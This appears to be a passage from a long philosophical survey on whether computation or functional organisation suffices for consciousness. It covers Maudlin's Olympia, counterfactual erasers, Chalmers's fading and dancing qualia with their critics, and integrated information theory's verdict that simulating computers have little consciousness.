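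Maudlin is arguing against the view that consciousness depends on a program in the abstract. He says that, for all he knows, a machine made of troughs and gears could be conscious, and he thinks a brain made of silicon or water pipes might be too. Functionalists who care about which parts actually cause which effects can accept everything he says about Olympia.

### Does Olympia compute?

Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, replied that Olympia does not compute, because the input to a computation has to be an active cause of what the machine does, and the water in Olympia's troughs does nothing to move the arm. If that is right, Olympia does not run the toothache program on the original data, even though it would do the right thing on any data. The first claim then no longer implies that Olympia has a toothache.

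The reply is plausible, but accepting it means giving up the idea that a machine runs a program whenever it satisfies the program's table of rules. The replacement is close to the causal view Maudlin favoured, and it needs a precise account of how the input must be a cause. Otherwise, an engineer could meet the requirement by redesigning the arm so that water from the full troughs helped push it along, and few people would think this turned the device into a thinking machine.

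Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, argued that whether a computation occurs depends entirely on changes in the material that carries it out and on what that material is disposed to do. A system can therefore run a program on some inputs even if it couldn't run it on all of them, much as a calculator with a broken 9 key still adds 2 and 3. On this account, neither the frozen copies of Klara nor the metal between their gears determines whether the arm is computing. The computationalist can give the same verdict with or without them, which resolves the conflict.

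Klein's account needs a way to exclude recordings, because a recording gets the right result on exactly one input. The natural way to do this is to look at dispositions. The calculator's circuits respond to the 2 and the 3, whereas the arm isn't disposed to respond to any trough. Klein's later paper *Olympia and Other O-Machines* compares Turing's O-machines with machines that replay a fixed series of changes. An O-machine can consult an "oracle", a component that supplies an answer in one step without working it out. Klein accepts that Olympia computes, but argues that it has a different architecture from the computer it replaces. We can tell them apart by where someone could intervene in their basic operations.

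Another reply, in *Conscious Computations*, is that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with an actual computation. An algorithm covers every possible input, while a computation takes a particular input to a particular output. On this view, the frozen copies belong to the algorithm but were not involved in the computation that took place.

### Erasing the alternatives

Zuboff's devices removed both the neurons' effects on one another and the brain's ability to respond differently to a different input. In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) found a way to remove only the second, and demonstrated it in a computer simulation of five connected neurons.

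A green light switches on two inputs to this network, enough to make all five neurons fire. A red or blue light switches on only one input, and only one neuron fires. The researchers recorded the five voltages under green light and played them back through a clamp that measures each neuron's voltage and injects current only if it differs from the recording. When they showed the network a red light during the replay, the clamp injected the missing current and all five neurons fired. When they showed it a green light, the clamp injected no current because the voltages already matched the recording.

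In the green case, the neurons excited one another just as they would have without the clamp, but they could not have done anything else. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a *counterfactual eraser*. If the network were a conscious brain whose experience depended on the computation it performed, switching on a clamp that injected nothing could change or end that experience.

The clamp is slightly less idle than Maudlin's piece of metal, because its amplifier keeps measuring every neuron and comparing the result with the recording. This adds some physical activity nearby, but it is hard to see why that should matter. The simulation shows only how such a clamp behaves. It provides no evidence about experience, and the argument would be just as good if nobody had run it.

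### A machine with two variables

Kanai and Ma use a tiny example to show how machines with the same output can differ inside. It has two variables, *x* and *y*, each of which is 0 or 1, and an input *u*. The rules are

next *x* = *y*

next *y* = *x* XOR *u*,

where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is *x*. Nobody claims that a system this simple is conscious, but suppose that some process in a brain worked this way and that we wanted to copy it.

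Let *x* start at 1 and *y* at 0, and let the inputs be 1, 0, 1, 0. At the first step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, which is 0, and *y* becomes 1 XOR 1, which is also 0. Continuing in the same way gives:

| Time | Input *u* | *x* (the output) | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 0 |

We could build at least four machines that produce the output 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 from this input.

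A **recurrent machine** has one physical register for *x* and another for *y*, and it updates both at every step. Each register's value feeds back into the machine's later states.

An **unrolled circuit** has no loops. It has a separate component for each variable at each time, from *x*₀ and *y*₀ to *x*₄ and *y*₄, and signals pass through it once from beginning to end. The component *y*₁ sets *x*₂, and *x*₂ together with the input sets *y*₃. (Philosophers and neuroscientists have used such circuits in the "unfolding argument" against theories that require loops for consciousness.)

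A **lookup table** stores the correct output for every possible series of inputs. With two possible inputs at each step, a table covering four steps needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 entries, including one for the start. A table covering a hundred steps would need more than 10³⁰ entries.

A **recording** stores the output 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and plays it back.

If we change the first input from 1 to 0, the recording is the only one that goes wrong. To tell the others apart, we have to reach inside them. Suppose we hold *y* at 1 from time 1 onwards:

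| Machine | Output if the first input is 0 | Output if we force *y* to 1 from time 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Unrolled circuit | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 if we force only *y*₁; 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 if we force every *y* component from *y*₁ on |
| Lookup table | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0 | It has no *y* to force |
| Recording | 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 | It has no *y* to force |

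We need to hold only one register in the recurrent machine. Forcing *y*₁ in the unrolled circuit changes *x*₂ and some of what follows, but *y*₂ is a different component and still takes its usual value. To imitate the recurrent machine's response, we have to force several components in a coordinated way.

No component of the table does what *y* does. If we labelled some of its memory addresses *y*, changing them would alter a few stored answers but not how the table produces the others. Kanai and Ma add that someone could organise a table to have such components, each affecting the next in the right way, but it would then be a working mechanism rather than a mere table.

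A fuller recording might also include the values of *y*, just as the neural replay includes every neuron. If we overwrote those values with 1s, the output would still be 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, because the *x* in a recording isn't computed from the *y*.

By Kanai and Ma's standard, only the recurrent machine has the organisation of the original. They leave open whether a persistent *y* matters for consciousness. The unrolled circuit makes that question hard because its states produce one another, and it differs from the recurrent machine mainly in using a new component at each step. Both differ much more from the table, so a functionalist might reasonably count both as running the process while denying that the table does.

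### Causes, tendencies and silent neurons

Kanai and Ma's test still depends on what *would* happen, so it is open to Maudlin's objection. Suppose we add a small counterfactual eraser to the recurrent machine, which restores the recorded values if anything departs from them. The output is then always 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, even if we change the first input or try to force *y*. If we treat the eraser as part of the machine, the machine has lost the organisation that was supposed to matter, even though the eraser never acts on the original input.

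Anyone who finds that unacceptable could decide that counterfactuals don't affect experience. But then a recording that goes through the right states might be conscious, and it becomes hard to rule out that Putnam's rock is conscious too. Klein discusses the connection between Maudlin's argument and the rock in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*.

A possible compromise is to require that each state of the system actually produce the next. The neural replay and the recording fail this requirement, while a brain with an idle eraser passes it. But the requirement needs a definition of "produce". On one familiar definition, a cause is an event without which the effect would not have happened. With the eraser switched on, a neuron would have fired even if the neuron that excited it had stayed silent, because the eraser's clamp would have made it fire. By that definition,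 the idle eraser has changed the causes. Gidon and colleagues instead use a mechanistic view, on which one neuron makes another fire if its pulse reaches the other cell and raises its voltage. The compromise works only with an account like this, or with a refined version of the familiar definition that can handle backup causes.

Another compromise, suggested by Klein's account, is to look at the tendencies of the parts themselves. A glass wrapped in foam won't break if dropped, but the glass itself is still fragile. Similarly, a neuron under an idle clamp keeps its ion channels and its tendency to respond to input, even though the clamp would override the response. If experience depends on these tendencies, the eraser does not affect it. Gidon and colleagues end their paper with a related suggestion, that "natural" counterfactuals might matter. These are built into a brain's composition and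 structure, so nobody could erase them without altering the brain. They offer this as an alternative to computationalism, but a chip's registers also have physical tendencies, so the suggestion does not by itself favour brains.

Neither compromise deals easily with silent neurons. When the register for *y* holds a 0, it has a definite voltage that the next component responds to, whereas a silent neuron sends nothing. As with Maudlin's severed synapse, cutting a silent neuron's connection to another cell changes nothing that happens in that cell while the neuron stays silent, but the cell can no longer respond to it. Someone who counts only active parts must say that the silent neuron contributed nothing to the person's experience, though in a computational description its silence may carry as much information as a pulse. At the other extreme, integrated information theory implies that a brain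 could be conscious with all its neurons silent, provided they could still affect one another.

These disagreements could have practical consequences. Suppose researchers record the neural activity of an animal in agony and replay it to study the circuits involved. The replay would hurt the animal again if the activity is enough for experience, but if the neurons also have to affect one another, the animal would feel nothing, even if it screamed. Gidon and colleagues suggest that visual implants might offer clues, because some blind patients already see when electrodes stimulate their visual cortex. If neurons have to affect one another, an implant that controlled too much of the cortex would diminish the patient's visual experience instead of improving it. But the patient's report depends on the signals that leave the visual cortex, and an accurate replay sends the same signals whether or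 not the patient sees anything.

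## Replacing neurons one at a time

A recording lacks a brain's organisation, so functionalists can deny that it feels anything. They can't give that reason for the system Block described in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), which has the organisation. He imagined a body that looks human but has no brain. Radio links connect its nerves to the people of China, whose government has agreed to run a human mind for an hour. Satellites display a letter that the whole country can see, and each of a billion citizens follows a single instruction. One citizen, for example, waits until the letter is G and input 17 arrives, then sends output 191 to the body and changes the letter to M.

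The instructions form a machine table of the kind Putnam had proposed. If the table describes you, the system is functionally equivalent to you for that hour. It would also have responded as you would to inputs that never came, because citizens were standing by to handle them. But Block doubted that there is anything it is like to be this system. If there isn't, pain can't simply be a state in such a table. Philosophers call the possibility of the right functional organisation without any experience *absent qualia*.

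A table of a billion instructions is very coarse, since just thirty neurons that can each fire or stay silent have 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combined states. The single letter also stands for the state of the whole mind, and nothing in the system corresponds to a particular neuron. A functionalist could therefore reject Block's system because it lacks the brain's parts. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* avoids this objection by considering a version at the level of neurons. China has too few people for this version, and they would be far too slow and would get bored and careless, but we can understand the case well enough to ask whether such a system would have a mind like ours.

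Block anticipated the complaint about speed. He replied that creatures might still have minds even if they lived so slowly that we could talk to them only with time-lapse photography. He also considered excluding any system whose parts have minds of their own, as Putnam had done with swarms of bees. His counterexample was a region where beings smaller than electrons fly spaceships in the patterns of our elementary particles to build up imitation carbon and oxygen. If you settled nearby and ate food grown from this imitation matter, your body would consist mainly of it after a few years. Block thought you would feel pain as before.

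His case rests on more than how odd it seems for a population to have feelings, since grey tissue seems an unlikely thing to have them too. We know that brains can have experiences because we have brains and experiences, but we know nothing comparable about populations. The body's screams aren't evidence of pain, because the system's designers built it to scream when we would, and that explains the screams whether or not it feels anything. The same is true of any brain simulation designed to reproduce a person's behaviour.

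### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, answered that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons produce experience, yet they do. Intuitions about strange systems lead to a stand-off, so he tried to get from the brain to the copy in small steps. He was defending the principle that experience is an organisational invariant, meaning that every *functional isomorph* of a conscious system has exactly the same experiences. A functional isomorph has the same pattern of causes among its parts, at a grain fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do. Its parts must also be in corresponding states, so a sleeping twin is not a functional isomorph of you while you are awake.

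Suppose that a silicon isomorph of you would have no experience. Surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that does the same local job. Sensors turn the incoming chemical and electrical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates a response, and other devices turn that response back into chemicals and currents for the neighbouring cells. The surgeons then replace an adjacent neuron, and the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. As the silicon region grows, only its edges still need to convert between digital and biological signals. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left, and if glia do anything that matters, they replace those too. Your functional organisation stays the same throughout, so you go on talking and acting as you would have otherwise.

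You begin with rich experience and, by assumption, end with none, so your experience must either vanish at a single step or fade over many.

If experience vanishes suddenly during the replacement, then someone could switch your whole field of experience off and on by swapping a single neuron for a chip and back. Chalmers thought this would require a sudden jump in the laws of nature unlike any we know of. He argued that even when small causes have large effects in physics, the effects depend continuously on the causes, so there are always intermediate cases.

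If experience fades, then somewhere in the middle of the series is a person Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe sees tepid pink where you would see bright red, hears the roaring crowd as a distant rumble, and feels a throbbing headache as a twinge. But he admires the bright uniforms and complains about the noise, because his organisation is the same as yours. If judgement is functional, he also *judges* that his experiences are vivid. He is therefore wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, although he is rational and attentive. People also lose experience gradually when they fall asleep, but their functioning changes too, unlike Joe's. Chalmers found it much more plausible that Joe's experience hasn't faded at all, which means the silicon isomorph is conscious.

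Searle instead imagined that, partway through the series of replacements, you realise you are going blind and want to cry out, but hear your own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in your brain could account for these horrified thoughts. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported your ordinary thoughts, and Searle would be unlikely to attribute the new ones to the chips.

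### Dancing qualia

Even if Joe's experience doesn't fade, a silicon isomorph might see blue where you see red. The people in between could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences are. Chalmers therefore needed a second argument, against *inverted qualia*, which are differences in the kind of experience that two isomorphs have.

Suppose the surgeons replace a tenth of your brain at a time. Red and blue are too far apart for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one of the steps must make a difference that a person could notice. The surgeons now install the silicon circuit for that step next to the neural circuit it would replace, with a switch between them. You look at a red apple and they flip the switch. Your experience changes, perhaps to blue, but you say nothing and notice nothing, because noticing would be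 a change in your functional organisation. They could flip the switch back and forth and make your experience "dance" while you calmly described the apple. Chalmers thought this even harder to accept than Joe. (The circuit has to be a small part of the brain. If the switch replaced half of it, someone might say that the operation had created a new person, who had no earlier colour to compare.)

He also warned that if such details matter, our experiences might be dancing already, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time while their functions stay the same. An identity theorist can reply that neurons remain neurons when their molecules are replaced, just as a river is still water after all its molecules have been replaced.

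The argument doesn't cover every case. The surgeons can't connect a circuit that runs at a very different speed, although they could test a slowed-down or sped-up version. They also can't give you a different past or detect a colour change too slight for anyone to notice. Chalmers considered these gaps unimportant. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), Chalmers has since come to regard fading qualia as the stronger of the two arguments.

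If both arguments succeed, then under the actual laws of nature, any two systems with the same functional organisation at a fine enough grain have the same experiences, though absent qualia might still be logically possible. The arguments also start from the observation that brains are conscious, so they can't explain why any organisation comes with experience. Chalmers calls the resulting view *nonreductive functionalism*, and materialists and dualists can both accept it.

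### Could Joe be wrong?

Some people are wrong about their experience on a large scale. In Anton syndrome, people who have gone blind insist that they can see. Chalmers answered that such patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe's reasoning is as good as yours. Block has since objected, as Mogensen reports, that Joe's introspective processes are misfiring completely, which is a good reason to say that something is wrong with him. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because he functions exactly as you do, but this follows only if healthy introspection depends on function alone, which Block denies.

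Schwitzgebel (2010) argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* that Joe might miss the change because, if the new circuit at the back of the brain passes exactly the same information to the front, introspection might well find no difference even though the experience had changed. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, similarly points out that a person's experience can change without the person noticing. People do overlook large changes in what they see, but often because their attention is elsewhere, and Chalmers stipulates that his subject is paying full attention. Schwitzgebel's explanation covers this case too, since the subject's introspection would receive the same signals however closely he paid attention.

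The reports themselves are poor evidence. Chalmers imagined undergoing the switch experiment himself. He predicted that he would report a constant red, and thought this would be hard for anyone to dispute seriously. But he would report a constant red whether or not his experience had changed, because his organisation fixes what he says. Bayes' rule for updating on evidence gives

odds of "unchanged" after the report = odds before × P(report | unchanged) / P(report | changed).

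His report has a probability of 1 whether or not he is still conscious, so it shouldn't change our opinion. If function also determines his private judgement, that judgement doesn't help him tell either.

A functionalist can reply that this argument would also discredit your present judgement that you are conscious, since your functional organisation fixes that judgement too, and you presumably don't regard it as worthless. Biological theorists can answer that neurons normally keep our judgements in line with our experiences, and that the surgery may break this connection without changing the judgements. Similarly, a fuel gauge can be reliable in ordinary cars but useless in one where a mechanic has replaced the tank's sensor with a device that always signals "full".

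The whole argument therefore rests on Chalmers's general principle that rational, attentive beings aren't massively wrong about their own experience. But the beings we learned this from all had neurons, so the evidence fits a principle limited to rational beings with ordinary brains equally well. Block therefore thinks the argument begs the question, and Seth agrees. Their objection is fair if the argument is meant as a proof, but the argument still shows what the other side has to accept, because anyone who denies that chips can support experience has to say what happens to Joe.

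### Vague experience

Mogensen tries to answer without choosing between fading and vanishing. He imagines a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace tiny pieces of it with gold. At some stage it becomes unclear whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, suppose an experience is a brain-wide pattern of activity in neurons. Replacing neurons makes it less clear that the activity counts as *brain* activity, but doesn't turn it into the pattern for a dimmer experience. So there is no definite fact about whether Joe has your vivid experience, but he definitely has no other, such as an experience of pale pink. He is therefore not a conscious person with false beliefs about what he is experiencing.

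Many philosophers, including Chalmers, doubt that experience can have borderline cases like this. Mogensen replies that a sharp boundary between conscious and unconscious life is hard to believe in because life evolved so gradually. He adds that the term "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who identifies experience with brain activity should expect experience to be vague too.

Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary we can't locate. On that view, experience would vanish when one particular neuron was replaced. Mogensen finds this less strange than Chalmers did. He imagines writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay just as bright until there is no sentence left.

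Sebastián and Martínez, whose 2024 paper Mogensen discusses, defend a sudden disappearance with an equation for the vividness of experience, H:

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵,

where L depends on the number of active neurons. Vividness stays constant when the right-hand side is zero. For a positive H, this means L + H² − H⁴ = 0, and the stable solution is

H² = (1 + √(1 + 4L)) / 2.

As L falls from 0 to −0.25, the stable level of H falls only from 1 to about 0.71. Just below −0.25, there is no positive solution and H drops to 0, so losing one more neuron could end a fairly vivid experience. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no reason to think that vividness follows such an equation. Also, H passes through every value between 0.71 and 0 on its way down, and we can't tell from the equation whether that takes a moment or a year.

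Mogensen's own proposal has a problem if the surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information. We would expect Joe to lose his visual experience and keep the rest, so he would be conscious but unaware that he had gone blind. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on *holism*, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Whether Joe still hears the crowd then depends on whether the entire pattern, including the silicon, still counts as brain activity.

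This has an odd consequence. A woman who lost her visual cortex in an accident would be blind but plainly conscious, since her remaining neurons would form a complete pattern of their own. If surgeons then gave her a perfect silicon replacement, it might become unclear whether she was conscious of anything, even sounds.

Holism is controversial, though Chalmers accepts it. Some neuroscientists reject the global view behind it and think local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But people may be unable to report such activity, so on these theories even a healthy person's judgements could miss some of their experience. Mogensen concludes that fading qualia are hard to defend from either position.

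### Can a chip do a neuron's job?

So far, the thought experiment has assumed that the chips work perfectly. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Cao (2022) argues that what a brain does limits what it can be made of much more than functionalists have assumed. Neurons do more than send pulses to one another. Nitric oxide, for example, passes freely through cell membranes, so it can affect cells without crossing a synapse. Seth explains that a replacement would have to detect it at an infeasible number of places. Single branches of a neuron can also release chemicals without the rest of the cell firing, and glial cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses. A neuron also changes internally as it works, and Cao counts these changes as part of its output because they alter how it responds later.

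A computer might calculate all this in theory. But simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation, and a chip would have to work as fast as a living cell while fitting in the same small space. Cao suggests that the laws of nature may rule out some of these simulations.

Seth adds a metabolic example. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) found that some pulses protect a neuron from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. A chip has no such compounds, but if it leaves out these pulses, the neighbouring cells receive different signals. To send them, it has to model the chemistry that the replaced neuron would have had.

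Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. Two systems can be functionally similar to some degree, but any change of material will make some difference. A replacement part might respond a millisecond late, or an arm might rise a millimetre higher than before. He expects these differences to accumulate as surgeons replace more neurons, and experience could change with them, slightly at first and then a great deal. Chalmers's point that brains are noisy anyway also applies here, but Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons alter their behaviour every time they operate, so small discrepancies compound over time.

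Chalmers replies to all these objections that his principle is only about functional isomorphs, so if no silicon isomorph can exist, the principle doesn't apply to silicon and the objections don't refute it. Cao agrees that her argument is compatible with the principle. But if silicon can't reproduce the brain's organisation at the grain that matters, we can't use the principle to learn whether a silicon brain would be conscious, which would have been its most interesting application. Seth makes a similar complaint about people who ask us to "just imagine" a silicon brain that may be impossible under the laws of nature.

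Functionalists could instead try to make their argument without perfect isomorphs. Suppose the chips are slightly inaccurate, so that Joe occasionally pauses for longer or chooses a different word. If his experience changes only slightly, that is no problem for functionalists. If he loses it entirely but still reasons and talks almost as you do, he is again massively wrong about himself, and Chalmers's objection applies almost as strongly as before. Godfrey-Smith could say that the chips fail to reproduce something especially important, such as the brain's large-scale electrical rhythms. If losing the rhythms noticeably changes what Joe thinks and says, he isn't even a rough functional copy. If it doesn't, Godfrey-Smith has to explain how Joe could be so mistaken.

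Lerchner's objection would apply even to a perfect chip. He ties experience to a system's physical constitution, so on his view surgeons who replace neurons with silicon keep the signals but remove what the experience was made of. This position is consistent, but Chalmers began with the same assumption, and Lerchner still has to say whether Joe's experience fades, vanishes or becomes indefinite. Lerchner also claims that real experiences have physical effects, which makes Joe's case more puzzling. If your pain helps to cause your cry, something else must cause Joe's identical cry once his pain has gone. This is possible, just as an electric motor can do the work of a muscle. But a functionalist will ask why we should think the pain is missing if the chips do everything it did.

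### From many chips to one processor

When the surgeons have finished, you have a separate chip for each of your 86 billion neurons. The chips all work at once, and each acts directly on particular others. In an ordinary process simulation, a processor instead updates numbers in memory one after another. Even if both systems produce the same behaviour, an argument that the system of chips is conscious may not apply to the program.

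Chalmers tried to extend it. He replaced each neuron with a tiny person who does its job, a neuron-level version of Block's population. These people then gradually double up, taking over one another's tasks and keeping written records of each neuron's state. If their number halves in each round, 37 rounds reduce 86 billion people to one. Chalmers attributed your experiences to the whole system, not to this last person. He argued that your experience survives if your causal organisation does, even among marks on paper.

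It is hard to say whether the organisation survives. In the network of chips, one chip directly changes the state of another. On paper, one neuron's mark can affect another's only through the worker. Someone who shares Shiller's worries about passive data could say that the doubling up has destroyed the organisation, while someone with a looser standard could say that the worker merely connects the parts indirectly. Speed matters too, because the last worker has to make 86 billion updates in the time each original worker had for one.

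Functionalists who deny that a lookup table is conscious cannot ignore these details and argue that experience must survive because every step is small and the reports never change. The same would be true if surgeons replaced a few neurons with a small table, then a larger group with a larger table, and so on until one unimaginably large table controlled the whole body. These functionalists must therefore accept that experience can disappear while the reports stay the same. They can explain this by saying that the table has lost the organisation that used to produce the reports. Anyone who thinks that a single processor has lost it too can give the same explanation.

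## Integrated information theory and the physical causes inside a computer

Whether a single processor has lost the organisation of 86 billion separate chips depends on which causes we count. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, counts only the effects that a system's physical parts have on one another. Tononi and Koch (2014) therefore concluded in *Consciousness* that a digital computer "would experience next to nothing", even if it behaved as we do and ran a faithful simulation of a human brain.

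### From features of experience to physical requirements

The theory starts from experience and works towards the brain. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out its current version in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022). They first claim that experience exists, which they think nobody can coherently doubt, because doubting is itself an experience. They then list five features that they think every conceivable experience has.

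Suppose a woman wakes up and sees a white wall, her bed and her body. Her experience exists for her. It is this particular experience and no other. She sees one scene rather than separate left and right halves. The scene has a border, which leaves out the wall behind her head. It has a structure, with her body on the bed and the bed in the room. Integrated information theory calls these features axioms and pairs each one with a requirement on the physical system that has the experience.

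| Feature of experience | Requirement on the physical system |
|---|---|
| Intrinsicality: it exists for itself | The system's parts must affect one another |
| Information: it is specific | The system's present state must pick out a particular past state and a particular next state |
| Integration: it is one whole | Dividing the system must weaken this power, however we divide it |
| Exclusion: it has definite limits | A definite set of parts must have the experience, neither more nor fewer |
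| Composition: it has structure | Groups of parts must have causes and effects of their own, and these must overlap |

The axioms in the left-hand column don't logically entail the requirements in the right. Albantakis and colleagues call the step an "inference to a good explanation", so one can accept all five axioms and reject the requirements. A functionalist might say that the woman's experience is unified by its role, because she can use all of it at once in deciding what to do. A story can be unified even when it is printed on separate pages, so the unity of what she experiences may not require a unified physical cause.

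Integrated information theory uses "physical" in an unusual sense. According to *Only what exists can cause* (Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues, 2022), to exist physically is to be able to affect things and be affected by them, with no further properties, such as mass or charge, left over. In this theory, it therefore doesn't matter whether a system is made of carbon or silicon.

### Calculating Φ

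A system of two units, A and B, is enough to show how the calculation works. Each unit is either on or off, and each copies the other at every step. If A is on now and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B will be on.

We first need to know how much the present state contributes to that outcome. Watching the pair may not tell us, because it may never enter some of its states. We therefore put it into each of its four possible states and record what follows. Only one of the four leads to "A off, B on", so the outcome would have a probability of ¼ if we picked the starting state at random. Given the actual state, its probability is 1. The theory measures the difference as

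p × log₂(p / p_random) = 1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 ibits,

where the ibit, or intrinsic bit, is the theory's own unit. The factor p at the front lowers the score of a system whose present state leaves its next state uncertain.

Next we look for the division that makes the least difference. To cut a connection, we replace the signal on it with random noise. If we cut the connection from A to B, then B will come on only half the time, and the probability of the outcome falls to ½. The loss is

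1 × log₂(1 / ½) = 1 ibit.

Cutting both connections costs 2 ibits. The theory asks for a similar calculation about the past states that could have led to the present one, and uses the smaller result. It then compares all possible cuts, dividing each loss by the largest loss that a cut of that size could cause. The undivided loss at the weakest cut is the *system integrated information*, φs. (In this pair the cuts tie at 1 ibit per connection. The theory breaks such ties in favour of the larger total loss, so φs is 2 ibits.)

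If B copies A but does not affect it, noise on the connection from B to A changes nothing, so φs is zero. φs is also zero for a system of any size if some part of it affects the rest but the rest does not affect that part. This includes every *feed-forward* system, in which signals travel in only one direction.

A brain contains many overlapping groups of neurons with φs above zero. The theory holds that only the group with the highest φs is conscious, and calls this group a *complex*. In one of the six-unit networks that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, four of the units have a φs of 0.27 ibits and all six together have 0.15, so only the four form a complex, even though the six are fairly integrated. Under the theory, the same rule settles whether to treat molecules, neurons or whole brain regions as the units, which is the grain-selection problem that Kanai and Ma left open. The right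 units are the ones that give the highest φs.

The last stage is to unfold the complex. We work out which past and future states of the complex's units each subset of them specifies, and how much of this would be lost if we divided the subset. If anything would be lost, the subset has a *distinction*, a link between a cause and an effect. A *relation* joins distinctions that concern the same units in the same states. Each distinction and relation has its own φ value, and Φ is the sum of these values. According to the theory, the resulting structure is what the experience is like, and Φ is how much experience there is.

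Φ depends heavily on how a network's units are wired. The published version of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* compares networks of six units in the same state. Φ is 7.65 ibits for a ring in which each unit copies the one before, and 11,452 ibits for a lattice with many different cross-connections, which has more than 1.5 million relations.

The theory also implies that Maudlin's idle machinery can affect experience. In a five-unit network with one unit, E, switched on, Φ is 22.26 ibits. If E is off, Φ is somewhat lower. If someone fixes E so that it can't come on, E drops out of the complex and Φ falls to 3.35 ibits, even though a unit that is off and a unit that is stuck off are both doing nothing at that moment. Integrated information theory therefore contradicts Maudlin's assumption that two systems with the same activity have the same experiences. Its supporters would presumably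 say that switching on a counterfactual eraser ends the experience even if the eraser never has to act. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) notes in its classification of objections to conscious computers that even inactive elements count.

### Three ways to count coins

The paper's most instructive example is a set of three tiny machines that count coins at a tollbooth. Each signals the gate to open after every eighth coin. Each has three on-off units, giving it 2³ = 8 joint states, one for each stage of the count. A coin moves the machine to the next stage, and without a coin it stays where it is. If we number the stages from 0 to 7, all three machines follow the same diagram. They differ in which pattern of on and off units stands for which stage, because their units affect one another in different ways.

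| Machine | φs of the whole | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 ibits | 21.01 ibits |
| Second | 2 ibits | 3.64 ibits |
| Third | 0 | Breaks into three small complexes, each with a low Φ |

These values are for when only the first unit is on. In the third machine, the first unit affects the other two, but they don't affect it. An ordinary binary counter has the same weakness, because its last digit flips with every coin, whatever the other digits are.

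The example is awkward for anyone who, like Putnam, thinks of a mental state as a single unstructured entry in a machine table, because the three machines share a table. It is less awkward for Chalmers. The machines' components follow different rules, so he can agree that the machines differ in organisation without having to agree that Φ measures a difference in experience.

### A computer that simulates four units

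*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised 2025), by Findlay, Marshall, Koch, Tononi and colleagues, applies the theory to a computer that simulates another machine. The simulated machine is a network of four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, connected in loops. The simulator is a basic stored-program computer, which holds its program in memory as ordinary computers do. It needs 117 units to reproduce what the network does with four.

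*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026), a long review of theories of consciousness, reports that the four-unit network has a Φ of 391.25 ibits. The computer has 29 times as many parts, and its outputs always match the network's, but its Φ is less than 6 ibits. By this measure, it has less than a sixty-fifth of the network's consciousness.

Tononi and colleagues say that a 117-gate computer has a φs of zero as a whole. Only parts such as the memory registers and the clock have a φs above zero, so the low figure presumably belongs to them. The clock illustrates why computers don't form a single whole. It drives the other components from one step to the next, but ordinarily nothing they do affects it, so noise on the connections back to the clock would make no difference.

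Loading another program changes the values in a computer's memory but not its wiring. Because φs depends on a system's state as well as its wiring, unchanged wiring alone doesn't guarantee the same result. But if the rest of a machine can't affect one of its parts, the whole machine has a φs of zero in every state, whatever program it runs. Findlay and colleagues conclude that the result doesn't depend on what the computer is simulating. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) extends the point to physical computers in general, but says only that a computer would "likely" break down into many parts whatever software it ran.

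In a coarser description of the computer, the theory allows several of the 117 units to count as one large unit, but only if the large unit is more irreducible than any of its parts. Grouping the units that store the value of P with those that work out its next value might give a large unit that behaves like P. But these gates have little in common except their work on P, so the group will usually fail this test. Many of them also work on Q, R and S, and they can't belong to four large units at once.

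The calculation shows what the theory implies for two small machines, so it is evidence against functionalism only if one already has reason to believe the theory. Chandaria and colleagues add that the network and the computer match only in their outputs and use different algorithms. Many functionalists would therefore hesitate to call them equivalent. They would object more strongly to Findlay and colleagues' next claim, that a computer could possibly simulate even the neurons in our brains without having our experiences.

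### More detail, or different hardware

On this theory, a substrate simulation and a process simulation fail to produce consciousness for the same reason. Suppose a laboratory runs the firing-rule program and then the molecular program on the same computer. The memory holds numbers for pulses during the first run and for ions and proteins during the second, but in both runs the transistors affect one another through the same wires, and the theory considers only those physical causes. As Murray Shanahan recalls in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Tononi and Koch considered software that simulates the biophysics of neurons in detail and reached the same conclusion as for any other program.

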